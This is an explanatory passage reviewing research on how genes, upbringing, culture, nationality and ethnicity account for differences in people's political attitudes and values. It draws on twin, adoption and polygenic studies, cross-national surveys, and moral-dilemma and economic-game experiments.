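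The influence of adoptive parents is hard to reconcile with twin research. Twin studies of political participation usually find that the shared environment, which includes the example parents set, explains little or none of the variation. Oskarsson and colleagues note this conflict and point out that other adoption studies have found results similar to theirs. Influences before and after birth contribute about equally to the resemblance between parents and children in voter turnout, education and crime. For entrepreneurship, the influence after birth is twice as large as the influence before it.

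The adoption and twin results conflict partly because they use different units. A child's chance of running roughly doubles if an adoptive parent ran, but few adoptees had such a parent and few ran themselves. By a rough calculation, the 3.4 points account for about 0.3% of the variance in who runs. Twin researchers usually treat a yes/no outcome as the result of an underlying tendency that follows a bell curve, and on that scale the figure is about 4%. A twin study with a few thousand pairs could easily miss an effect that small. Upbringing can therefore explain half of the resemblance between parents and children but very little of the variation among citizens.

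The conflict is milder for political attitudes, since the pooled twin studies assigned 18% of the variation in ideology to the shared environment. The shared environment's influence can also last into middle age. In *Uncovering the Source of Patrimonial Voting*, Ahlskog and Brännlund (2021) used twins aged 51 to 66 to examine why wealthier Swedes tend to be further to the right. The effect of wealth seemed much weaker when they compared identical twins with each other. Much of the link between wealth and politics came from environments the twins had shared.

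### From DNA to heritability

Adoption and twin studies infer genetic influence from family relationships. In a genome-wide association study, researchers examine DNA itself, at up to millions of places where people commonly differ by a single letter. At each place, they test whether people with one letter score higher on a trait than people with the other. So many tests would produce thousands of false positives at the usual significance threshold, so researchers typically accept a result only if chance would produce it less than once in 20 million tests.

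They can then combine the results into a polygenic index, a prediction of the trait from a person's DNA:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

Each x is the number of copies of a variant the person carries (0, 1 or 2), and each w is that variant's estimated effect. The effects are usually tiny, so an index may combine thousands of variants.

*Missing compared to what?* reports that heritability estimates from DNA are lower than estimates from relatives, and usually far lower, for traits ranging from height to political preferences. Intelligence is the best-documented example. Twin studies put its heritability at 54%. In a study of 78,308 people by Sniekers and colleagues, the measured variants together accounted for 20% of the variance in intelligence, but an index built from them predicted only 2% to 4.8% of the variance in new samples.

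The gap between 20% and 4.8% arises mainly because researchers can estimate thousands of tiny genetic effects only imprecisely, and larger samples narrow the gap. The gap between 54% and 20% is harder to interpret. Some of it may come from rare variants that the study did not measure, in which case the twin estimate could be right. The rest may come from errors in the twin estimate, such as counting the effect of identical twins' more similar environments as genetic.

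*Missing compared to what?* emphasises errors of this second kind. A model from 1973 showed that when parents teach their children a trait, the resulting family resemblance can look just like genetic inheritance. The estimates also depend heavily on how researchers model the family. The geneticist Newton Morton's group first put the heritability of IQ at 75%, then at 67%. In 1982, with somewhat more data and a new analysis, the group put it at 31% and attributed another 42% of the variation to cultural inheritance.

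### Comparing brothers and sisters

DNA-based estimates can be too high as well. Suppose a gene variant with no effect on opinions is more common in Lisbon than in rural Portugal, and people in Lisbon are more tolerant of divorce. A genome-wide study that ignored geography would link the variant to tolerance. Parents' genes cause a similar problem. If some of a mother's variants helped her stay in school, she may fill the house with books, and her children will benefit even from variants they did not inherit.

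Comparing siblings removes most of this confusion. A parent has two copies of each gene and passes on one at random. If Duarte has a higher index than his sister, the difference is due to chance and not to their region, their ancestry or the books in their home, which are the same for both. So if siblings with the higher index consistently tend to hold different opinions from those with the lower one, that is good evidence that the genetic difference has an effect.

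*Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis* (Fletcher, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that comparing siblings typically cuts the link between a polygenic index and a trait by more than half. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* combined family data from 17 groups of participants and found that, for 27 of 34 traits, something other than the direct effect of a person's own genes contributed substantially to the genetic associations.

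In simulations and family data, Fletcher and colleagues found that even sibling comparisons generally fail to isolate the direct effect of a person's genes. One possible reason is that siblings influence each other. If Duarte's genes make him more tolerant and he persuades his sister to be more tolerant too, the difference between them shrinks even though his genes have affected both.

Some of the most useful recent evidence on political attitudes comes from Swedish twins born between 1943 and 1958, who answered a survey in 2009 and 2010. They rated proposals such as accepting fewer refugees and introducing a language test for citizenship. Among 1,584 pairs of fraternal twins, a one standard deviation increase in the polygenic index for education made attitudes to immigration more favourable by 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations. Controlling for the twins' actual education reduced the effect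 by just over a quarter, so most of it probably arose in other ways.

Squaring 0.135 gives about 0.018, so this index accounts for roughly 2% of the variance in attitudes to immigration. The index is imprecise and covers only variants related to education, so this figure is not an estimate of heritability. The result does show that genetic differences between full siblings can affect a political attitude, but it would be hard to predict most people's opinions from such an index.

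Rafael Ahlskog, who also worked on the study of wealth, used the same survey to compare economic attitudes with a genetic index for cognitive performance. *Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left or right* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the index had practically no average effect on economic conservatism, but a higher index made people from poorer families more left-wing and people from affluent families more right-wing. Ahlskog measured affluence by comparing the parents' income and education with those of other adults in their parish.

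Ahlskog's explanation is that cognitive ability helps people work out which policies benefit their class. As a check, he looked at social issues, where class interests matter less, and found that a higher index made people less conservative whether they grew up rich or poor. This supports his explanation, but these twins grew up in Sweden when class dominated its politics, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

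Effects that depend on class could help explain why DNA-based estimates are lower than twin estimates. Suppose a genetic index raises conservatism by 0.1 standard deviations in the affluent half of the population and lowers it by the same amount in the poorer half. The index accounts for 1% of the variance in each half, but its average effect is zero, so a DNA-based study of the whole population would find nothing. A twin study would count that 1% as heritability, even though the direction of the effect depends on class, because both twins grow up in the same class and identical twins also have the same index.

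### Two societies with the same genes

Heritability may depend on the society in which researchers measure it, as well as on class. In *Cultural evolution of genetic heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021) argue that heritability reflects culture as well as genes, and should differ between societies in partly predictable ways. Identical schooling for every child would raise heritability by reducing environmental differences between families, and a shared religion or media should do the same.

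In two hypothetical societies, people answer a question about tradition on a scale from 0 to 100. Genetic differences are equally large and have the same effects in both, but upbringing varies much more in one than in the other.

| | Uniform society | Diverse society |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 46.5 | 53.5 |
| Variance from genes | 30 | 30 |
| Variance from upbringing | 10 | 70 |
| Variance from personal experience and noise | 20 | 20 |
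| Total variance | 60 | 120 |
| Heritability | 50% | 25% |

Heritability is twice as high in the uniform society, although genes have exactly the same effects in both. As in Lewontin's example of two handfuls of corn, neither heritability figure explains why the societies' averages differ by seven points. In a pooled sample with equal numbers from each society, that difference would account for 12% of the variance, the same share as in the 12/48/40 survey.

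Patterns within countries can even run in the opposite direction to patterns between them. Uchiyama and colleagues give the example of vitamin D, which the body makes in sunlight. Within France, northerners have less of it than southerners. But across Europe, people in northern countries have more of it than people in southern ones, probably in part because they eat more oily fish and cod liver oil. Someone relying on the French pattern would wrongly predict that Norwegians have less vitamin D than Italians.

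DNA can't easily show what causes differences between countries either. Uchiyama and colleagues cite evidence that genetic indices based on people of European ancestry have only 42% of their usual effect in people of African ancestry. A country's average index may therefore be low because the index works badly there.

Reading is a good example of culture changing heritability. In kindergarten, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 84% among Australian twins but only 33% among Swedish and Norwegian twins. A year later, it was 80% among the Australian twins and 79% among the Scandinavian twins. Australian children start compulsory reading lessons in kindergarten, while Scandinavian children start a year later. Until then, how well a Scandinavian child reads depends heavily on what the parents teach at home. Once school gives everyone similar lessons, differences in home teaching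 matter less and heritability rises.

The same thing may not happen with values, because a uniform culture can also suppress the effects of genes. Suppose the uniform society punishes anyone who questions tradition, so that people's dispositions affect their answers only half as much. Halving an effect divides its variance by four, so the genetic variance would fall from 30 to 7.5 and heritability would be 20%, lower than in the diverse society. Uchiyama and colleagues accept that either effect can be stronger. They suggest that fertility became more heritable in the United States in the mid-twentieth century because people gained more freedom to choose how many children to have.

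This flexibility makes the theory harder to test, since either high or low heritability could fit it after the fact. To test it fairly, researchers would have to predict, before collecting the data, whether a culture will suppress the effect of genes on a particular attitude. They would also need a wider range of societies. In twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, 94% of the pairs came from Western populations, and all five countries in the pooled study of political ideology are Western.

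Among Americans, the heritability of IQ is 61% in very affluent families but 26% in very poor ones, while in western Europe and Australia it varies much less with family wealth. Many researchers think that affluent children have more opportunities to develop their talents, so small genetic differences lead to large differences in IQ. Uchiyama and colleagues instead emphasise that poor American children differ greatly in their schools and homes. In a poor country where everyone's schools are equally bad, heritability should be low if the first explanation is right and high if the second is.

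The heritability of political attitudes can vary widely within a single society. In data from Minnesota, *Genes, Ideology, and Sophistication* (2021) put the heritability of conservatism on social and political issues at 57% overall, but at 74% among the best-informed fifth of the public and 29% among the less informed half. Well-informed people may be better at finding the positions that suit their dispositions. They may also give more consistent answers, which would reduce measurement error and raise estimated heritability even if genes influenced everyone equally.

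All these doubts concern how to divide the differences between people in one society into genetic and environmental parts, not how large those differences are. If the true heritability of political ideology were 20% instead of 40%, the other 20 points would count as environmental, and people would disagree as much as before. Most aggregation rules need only people's opinions. A majority vote counts Duarte's opinion of divorce the same way whether it comes from his genes, his parents or his own divorce. Causes would matter under a rule that gave less weight to opinions instilled by propaganda, but heritability would be little help in applying it. In a country where everyone heard the same propaganda, the opinions it produced could still be highly heritable.

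## Cross-national surveys of values

Twin studies leave out differences between countries. To measure those, researchers need to ask large samples of people in many countries the same questions. In these surveys, most of the variation is within countries, but the share between countries differs greatly by topic.

### Six preferences in 76 countries

In 2012, the polling company Gallup put 12 questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries for the Global Preference Survey. These countries contain about 90% of the world's population, and each country's sample, typically of 1,000 people, was nationally representative. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the answers to measure patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, positive reciprocity (returning favours) and negative reciprocity (punishing unfair treatment, even at a cost). Most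 of these are general priorities, so they are close to values, although trust is partly a belief about other people.

Falk and colleagues chose the questions by testing which ones best predicted people's behaviour in experiments with real stakes. To measure patience, they had respondents choose five times between a sum of money today and a larger sum in a year. Each offer depended on the previous choice, which narrowed down how much extra a person wanted for waiting. The sums were proportional to each country's median household income. Gallup translated every question into the local language and back again, and tested the questions in 22 countries. During the trial, a question about punishing unfair behaviour confused some people because it didn't specify who had been treated unfairly, so Falk and colleagues split it in two.

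Differences between countries accounted for 13.5% of the variation in patience, 12.3% in altruism, 12.0% in positive reciprocity, 9.0% in risk taking, 8.2% in trust and 7.0% in negative reciprocity. Some of the remaining variation is noise, but Falk and colleagues are confident that correcting for it would still leave the country share below half.

Although these shares are modest, national differences are easy to detect. For each trait, Falk and colleagues compared all 2,850 pairs of countries, and about four-fifths of the pairs differed at the 1% significance level. With 1,000 people in each sample, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation is significant at that level. Most countries therefore differ from each other in average patience, even though nationality explains little of how patient people are.

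Age, sex and self-rated skill at maths explain little of the remaining variation. Falk and colleagues found that these characteristics and nationality together accounted for 11% to 17% of the total variation, depending on the trait. Replacing countries with regions within countries raised this to between 17% and 22%, though part of that rise probably comes from chance differences between small regional samples.

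### Variation by subject

Estimates of how much of the variation between people is due to culture have ranged from 2% to 36%. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, argue that researchers should instead ask which parts of life vary between cultures. They calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC) by country, which is the share of variation that lies between countries, for 243 items in the latest wave of the World Values Survey, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. Twenty graduates then sorted the items by subject, and an item counted towards a subject only if at least 60% of them put it there.

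| Subject | Average share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption | 17% |
| Migration | 17% |
| The economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |

The share of disagreement due to nationality is more than three times as large for sexuality as for science and technology, so any single figure for "values" mostly reflects the mix of questions in the survey. That share was no higher than 50% for any item, so even on the subjects where countries differ most, differences between people in the same country account for at least half of the disagreement.

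Earlier work found a similar pattern. Palikot and colleagues cite one study that put the share at about 25% for being devout, and others that put it at about 40% for religiosity. Hanel and colleagues (2019), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, found that countries were generally much more similar than different, but that similarity was relatively low on personal moral issues.

The importance of family had an extremely low ICC, and Palikot and colleagues conclude that people value family nearly everywhere. But a low share of variance between countries, like this one or the 9% for science and technology, can also occur when people disagree in the same way within every country.

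The figures also depend on how researchers sort the questions and choose the countries. Economic values had an average share below 10% when Palikot and colleagues sorted the questions by the survey's own sections, compared with 13% when they used the graduates' sorting. Adding data from the European Values Study brought the sample to 147,260 people in 88 countries, with a much higher proportion of Western countries. The pattern of shares in this larger sample correlated at only 0.60 with the original one. The pattern changed little when they grouped people by seven cultural zones, 791 regions or 3,524 towns, villages and other residential areas instead of by country.

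Palikot and colleagues offer three explanations for why values vary more on some subjects than on others. Older parts of human life may have had longer to diverge, subjects with more influences acting on them may vary more, and evolution may leave societies less freedom on some matters than on others. For example, children can't survive without care, so every lasting society has to value it, but societies can have children under many different rules about sex. Each explanation has exceptions. If age explained the variation, the qualities people want in children should vary widely, since raising children is at least as old as religion, but they vary little. Palikot and colleagues formed the explanations after seeing the results, so testing them would require other data.

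### A shared ranking of values

The country share doesn't show what all countries have in common, but comparing how the same people rate different values can. Suppose Portuguese respondents give an average rating of 5.2 to helping the people close to them, 4.6 to security and 2.3 to power, while Estonians give 5.0, 4.2 and 2.1. The countries differ by at most 0.4 points on any value, but both rate helping those close to them 2.9 points above power. An ICC for each value would reflect only the small differences between the countries, not this large gap between values.

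The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values. In 2001, he and Anat Bardi compared their average importance among teachers in 56 countries, students in 54, and representative or nearly representative samples in 13. The most important values were usually benevolence (caring for people close to you), self-direction (thinking and choosing for yourself) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Power, tradition and stimulation usually came last, while security, conformity, achievement and hedonism were in between. In 83% of the samples, the ratings correlated at 0.80 or more with the pattern across all countries, which means the common pattern accounted for at least 64% of the variance among each of those samples' ten average ratings.

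Agreement between national averages is some of the best survey evidence for a species-wide component in human values, but it doesn't prove that individuals agree. If half the population of every country put power first and the other half put it last, the national averages for power would still match.

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined how far individuals agree about values. They used three datasets, each based on a different measure of values: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 respondents to the World Values Survey in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were highly important everywhere, and consensus on them was high.

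Using several samples matters because students and teachers may resemble their counterparts abroad more than other people do. If only students and teachers had shared the ranking, the agreement might have reflected what universities and schools have in common across countries.

Fischer and Schwartz also tested the idea that a national culture consists of shared values. To fit this idea, people within a country must agree on how important a value is and differ from people in other countries, so benevolence would not fit if it were important everywhere. Only conformity values were good candidates. They concluded that their results refute strong claims that culture determines values.

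Two features of the questionnaires may exaggerate the consensus. Some people may rank helpfulness above power because it sounds more admirable, whatever they privately care about. The values are also very general. Hanel and colleagues point out that people of many backgrounds might agree that burning a religion's holy scriptures is wrong, but disagree about whether it should lead to corporal or capital punishment. People can therefore rank values the same way and still disagree bitterly in their attitudes and moral judgements, including on the specific questions, such as punishments, that governments usually have to decide.

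### Ethnic groups and other divisions within countries

People can be grouped by ethnicity as well as nationality. In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity*, Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg (2015) examined ethnic groups in 76 countries, using answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study from 1981 to 2008. Their definition of an ethnic group varied by country. They used language in Zambia, where over 99% of respondents identified as Black but spoke 18 languages. In Venezuela, they used racial categories because all respondents reported speaking Castilian Spanish.

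They tested whether ethnicity helped predict people's answers after controlling for age, sex, education and income. In the average country, it did for 43% of the questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The figure was 67% in South Asia but 17% in Latin America. Yet the cultural FST between ethnic groups averaged only 1.2%, so nearly 99% of the variation within the average country was within ethnic groups. By the same measure, 7.4% of the variation in the whole sample was between countries, a larger share than was between ethnic groups even in India, where those groups differed most.

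The 7.4% is only one estimate. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* compares several studies and reports that Muthukrishna and colleagues found estimates of 10% to 20% when they compared the United States or China with other countries. Their study compared countries in pairs and used different questions and coding, so its results don't contradict the 7.4%.

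Since ethnic groups overlap so much in their values, a country with many of them needn't have more varied values. Two people from the same country give different answers to a randomly chosen question 53% of the time on average, ranging from 43% in Jordan to 60% in Zambia. Across countries, this figure had almost no correlation with ethnic diversity (−0.03). Germany and South Korea have little ethnic diversity but varied values, while Pakistan and Egypt have the opposite combination.

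The cultural FST can make a division look smaller than it is. Desmet and colleagues imagine a question with four possible answers and two ethnic groups of equal size. In one society, 90% of the first group choose answer B and 10% choose A, while the second group does the reverse. The FST is 0.64. In another society, the first group splits evenly between A and B and the second between C and D. These groups have no answer in common, but the FST is only 0.33 because people also disagree within each group.

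As a check, they used a second index, χ² (chi-squared), which measures how far each group's answers depart from those of the whole population:

χ² = sum over all groups and answers of: group's share of population × (answer's share in group − answer's share overall)² / answer's share overall

For the two imaginary societies, this gives 0.64 and 1, so it ranks the complete separation higher. In the real data, the two indices put countries in almost the same order (correlation 0.98), so the flaw doesn't seem to affect the comparison between countries much.

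Desmet and Wacziarg (2018), in *The Cultural Divide*, calculated the cultural FST for eleven kinds of group in the United States, using 76 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes, values and behaviour. The table shows how much of the variation lay between the groups.

| Groups defined by | 1972–73 | 2016 | Average, 1972–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
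| Religion | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Family income | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Age | 2.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Work status | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Region | 1.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Ethnicity | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Political party | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Size of town or city | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Race | 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Gender | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Each of the eleven characteristics explains, on average, about 1.5% of the variation in answers over the long run. These shares can't be added up because the groups overlap. Education and income, for example, partly pick out the same people. When Desmet and Wacziarg used all eleven characteristics together, they explained between 11% and 16% of the variation, depending on the year. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain among Americans who matched on all eleven.

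Some of the 76 questions show sharper divisions than the average. The shares tended to be higher for questions on free speech, sex and religious behaviour, and lower for questions on marriage and government spending. Sex and religion also stand out in comparisons between countries.

### Civil conflict and small shares

Ethnic differences in values could matter even with a share of 1.2%. Desmet and colleagues tested whether they do by comparing three possible sources of civil war. People might feel hostile to anyone with different values, to anyone from another ethnic group, or to other ethnic groups only to the extent that those groups have different values. The researchers measured the first with the diversity of answers in each country, the second with its ethnic diversity, and the third with χ², the overlap between ethnicity and values.

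Only the overlap between ethnicity and values was associated with more conflict. In a typical year, a country in the sample had a 14.2% chance of being in a civil war. This chance was about 2.2 percentage points higher, or 15% of the baseline risk, when the overlap was one standard deviation higher, after controls for income, geography, previous conflict and other factors. Ethnic diversity alone had no significant effect, while countries with more diverse values had somewhat less conflict. In the published 2017 version of the study, Desmet and colleagues report that public goods provision is also worse where ethnicity and values overlap more.

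The causation could run the other way. The data on wars cover 1945 to 1999, but the surveys took place between 1981 and 2008, so a war may have driven groups' values apart before they were surveyed. When Desmet and colleagues used only questions on which the diversity of answers had stayed stable over time, the effect shrank from 15% of the baseline risk to 10%. When they used only wars after 1970 and respondents born before 1950, it was 13%. These checks make it less likely that wars explain the whole result, but they don't rule it out. They also don't address the possibility that a third factor, such as discrimination, causes both the differences in values and the violence.

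Although the result is only a correlation, it shows that the size of a share of variation is a poor guide to its political importance. Variation within groups may matter less for conflict because it gives people no obvious side to join. A dispute over a religious law doesn't divide people by ethnicity if every ethnic group contains both supporters and opponents, but the same amount of disagreement can set two groups against each other if one mostly supports the law and the other mostly opposes it. So a small between-group share isn't enough to show that a decision procedure can safely ignore groups.

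### Response styles and unequal meanings

All these shares are calculated as if the same answer meant the same thing everywhere. But people in some countries may agree with statements more readily, or prefer the ends of a scale. Suppose that opinion in two equally large countries is identical, with a variance of 9, but everyone in one country adds a point to every answer. The ICC would then be about 0.03 instead of zero. If that country's true average were one point lower than the other's, the same habit would hide the difference completely.

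To correct for a habit of giving high ratings, researchers who use Schwartz's values usually subtract each person's average rating across all the values from their rating of each one. The adjusted scores measure how much a person favours one value over another, but they leave out any real difference in how strongly people hold values in general.

Another problem is that people may judge themselves against their neighbours. A patient person whose neighbours are even more patient may report being impatient, which would make countries look more alike than they are. Choices between sums of money should be less affected by this than self-ratings. In the Global Preference Survey, the country share rises steadily with the weight of concrete choices about money or gifts in a trait's score. These choices make up 71% of the score for patience, which has the highest country share, and none of the scores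 for trust and negative reciprocity, which have the lowest. Six traits are too few to show that self-ratings cause the differences in country share, since the traits differ in other ways too.

Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both problems as explanations for their results. That supports their finding of broad consensus on general values, but the same problems could still affect answers to the hundreds of other questions in international surveys.

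The same question can also mean different things to different people. "Most people" may suggest fellow villagers to one respondent and strangers in a city to another, so two equally trusting people may disagree about whether most people can be trusted. Researchers look for such problems by testing whether answers to related questions correlate in the same way in every country. *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* reports that two sets of World Values Survey questions, one on trust in various groups and one on whether acts such as cheating on taxes are justifiable, pass a test called metric invariance. This means that for each question, a given increase in the underlying trait goes with the same increase in answers in every country.

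Metric invariance is enough for comparing how trust relates to income in different countries, but not for comparing average trust. Comparing averages requires a stricter condition, scalar invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers wherever they live. The country shares depend on comparisons of averages, so metric invariance alone can't validate them.

Another reason for caution is that a country could rank very differently on a trait such as patience depending on the survey used. Across 60 countries, Falk and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between their measure of trust and the one in the World Values Survey. Their measure of patience had a correlation of only 0.09 with the closest question in that survey, which asked whether thrift is an especially important quality for children to learn. They suggest that this question reflects views about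 raising children more than a person's own patience.

### Schwartz's view of culture

Schwartz argued in 2014 that a society's culture is a system of expectations outside any individual, rather than the average of its members' private values. People meet these expectations in laws, schools, workplaces and the media, and respond to them in different ways. Schwartz therefore does not take wide disagreement within a country as evidence that its culture is weak. On this view, national averages are an indirect sign of a culture, and the share of variation in values that lies between countries doesn't measure its power.

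Schwartz is right that surveys of private opinion could miss most of a culture's influence, just as twin studies miss the effect of a law that everyone lives under. But if people in a country with a strong culture can either agree or disagree with each other, researchers can't use those surveys to test whether a culture is strong. They would have to study its laws and institutions directly.

Schwartz's argument also doesn't make the shares less important in practice. A vote on divorce counts what people want, including their wish to change the expectations they live under. A country's culture, in his sense, would matter separately only if the aggregation rule gave weight to institutions or traditions as well as to people.

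### Change over time

The country shares are snapshots, and some have been rising. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tracked 40 values in the World Values Survey from 1981 to 2022 and found that countries had grown further apart on average. They diverged most on values that emphasise tolerance and self-expression, and the divergence was especially large between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Neighbouring countries, however, became more alike. The overall trend contradicts the expectation that trade, travel and shared media would give the whole world the same values.

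Even a moderate divergence between country averages can raise the country share considerably. In the 12/48/40 survey, the share would rise from 12% to 22% if the standard deviation of the country averages grew from about 3.5 points to 5 while variation within countries stayed the same.

In the United States, the average of the eleven shares fell until the late 1990s and then rose, but in 2016 it was still lower than in the early 1970s. The regions had become more alike, and so had the age groups. Desmet and Wacziarg give the example of whether an atheist should be allowed to make a speech against religion. In 1972, 80% of people in the largest cities said yes, compared with 58% in the smallest towns and rural areas. By 2016, the figures were 80% and 78%.

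Political parties moved further apart, with their share rising from about 1.0% in 1990 to 2.3% in 2016. In the version of the study published in 2021, with data up to 2018, Desmet and Wacziarg report growing divides along both political and religious lines. But the gap between parties can widen without anyone changing their values, because people can switch to a party that suits them better. A UCLA Anderson Review article on later research by the same economists attributes the realignment of American parties to this kind of sorting, in which the parties have come to represent clusters of values that already existed.

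People can also sort themselves between countries by emigrating to places where others share their values. The share of variation that lies between countries would then rise even if nobody changed their mind. Surveys that question different people each time, like the World Values Survey, can't separate this from real changes of opinion. They can show how national averages move, and Jackson and Medvedev found that two dimensions captured 80.7% of the variation in the 40 values across nations. The main one runs broadly from traditional and restrictive values to secular and permissive ones. The 80.7% covers only differences between nations. If 15% of all variation lay between countries, the two dimensions would account for about 12% of the differences between people.

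## Experiments and fieldwork across societies

International surveys mostly ask general questions, and people who answer these alike may still disagree about particular cases. The surveys also mostly reach people who live with national laws, schools and media. To compare societies on concrete questions, researchers have given people moral dilemmas, stories about wrongdoing and real money to divide. Some have taken these tasks to communities of herders, farmers and hunter-gatherers that surveys rarely reach.

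### Three trolley cases in 42 countries

The largest comparison of sacrificial dilemmas uses three versions of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway railway car by causing another person's death. In Switch, the bystander can divert the car onto a side track where one person is standing. Loop is the same, except that the side track leads back towards the five, so they survive only because the car hits the one person and stops. In Footbridge, the bystander has to push a large person off a bridge into the car's path.

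*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, but the percentages varied. Americans, for example, were much more willing to make the sacrifice than people in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues suggest that basic features of human thinking explain the order, and that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

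The order of the three cases is a pattern in national percentages, and people can still disagree a lot about each case. By a rough calculation from the three averages, differences between the cases account for only about 7% of the variance in the yes/no answers. Differences between countries may also account for little. If national acceptance of Footbridge had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, country differences would account for about 4% of the variance in answers to that case.

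Awad and colleagues link national levels of acceptance to relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can find new friends and partners. Other research, mostly in the West, has found that people who endorse these sacrifices seem less trustworthy. Where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid expressing such an opinion, or even holding it. Relational mobility correlated with acceptance of the three sacrifices at 0.56 to 0.67, though the pattern came mostly from Asian countries.

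The visitors were far from typical of their countries. Among the roughly 20,000 who gave demographic details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, educated internet users may differ less from country to country than other people do, which would make countries look more similar than they are.

Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological studies in 36 countries and reported little difference between Western and other cultures. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) points out that 39% of the participants were in the United States, and that the project recruited only through universities and an online work platform. It also found that the project's design had little power to detect cultural differences. A reanalysis in the same paper, using other measures of culture, barely changed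 the results, but it couldn't make up for the lack of variety in the sample.

### The Moral Machine

The trolley answers came from an extra feature of the Moral Machine, a website that mainly asks what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing one of two groups. The groups differed in up to nine ways, such as their number, age, sex and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people. Their strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things being equal, the chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones.

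Almost 500,000 users also reported their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These characteristics had small effects, and none reversed any of the nine preferences. Individuals may still have disagreed with each other. In the Global Preference Survey, too, age and sex explained little of the variation within countries, which was large.

Awad and colleagues then sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing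 humans over pets.

The clusters don't show how large the national differences are. Before sorting the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled all nine preferences to have the same spread, so a preference on which countries nearly agreed counted as much as one on which they differed widely. They also used only national averages, which leave out disagreement within each country.

The users chose to take part, so even a sample of millions may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues are somewhat reassured that countries culturally closer to the United States in the World Values Survey also gave answers closer to American ones on the Moral Machine (correlation 0.49). But they warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. A German ethics commission had already rejected one of the most popular preferences in 2017, ruling that self-driving cars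 should not choose between people by age.

### Trolley problems in two small communities

Both website studies left out people without internet access. In *Small-scale utilitarianism*, Winking and Koster (2021) took trolley problems to a village of about 350 indigenous Mayangna and Miskito farmers in Nicaragua. They also wrote versions with a cattle stampede, in which a man could save five people by closing a gate or by pushing someone into the animals' path.

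In the first study, about 94% of 95 adults said they would pull the switch, and 78% said they would push the man off the bridge. In the stampede, 94% said they would close the gate and 62% said they would push. These rates were higher than those in nearly all of the 42 countries. In the second study, 120 adults rated the same actions on a five-point scale. Pulling the switch averaged 3.70 and pushing the man 3.64, a difference that chance could easily explain.

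The results from the village therefore only weakly support the universal order. Pushing was less popular in all four comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first study's stampede scenario. The samples were small, with about 30 people per version in the first study and 60 in the second, so Winking and Koster could have missed a modest difference.

They also recorded people's comments, which were often about the community. One villager said that burying five people would be a lot of work, and another that five deaths would leave many children abandoned. In contrast, an earlier team had found that very few of the Yali of Papua, in Indonesia, were willing to sacrifice one person for five. The researchers attributed this to fear of revenge by the dead man's relatives. If so, the Yali were weighing consequences, just as the Nicaraguan villagers were, and the two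 communities may have differed more in their circumstances than in their values.

### Dividing money and food

Economic games measure what people do when their choices cost them money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so the second player can punish the first by giving up their own share.

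A team led by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to slightly more than half. People in some societies accepted almost any offer, while people in others often rejected low ones. In two New Guinea societies, some players even rejected offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. No society's players behaved as if they cared only about their own earnings.

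*Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* reports more variation between groups than earlier research had found. People were more generous in societies with more market trade and in those where people benefited more from cooperating in everyday life. These two features explained a substantial part of the differences between societies, but not necessarily the differences between individuals. Individual economic and demographic characteristics did not consistently explain how people played the experimental games.

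Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace later found that cooperation varied widely between villages of a single people in India, and argued that local circumstances mattered more than culture. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Culture does account for variation in game behaviour* (2012) that this work extended their own findings and did not contradict them.

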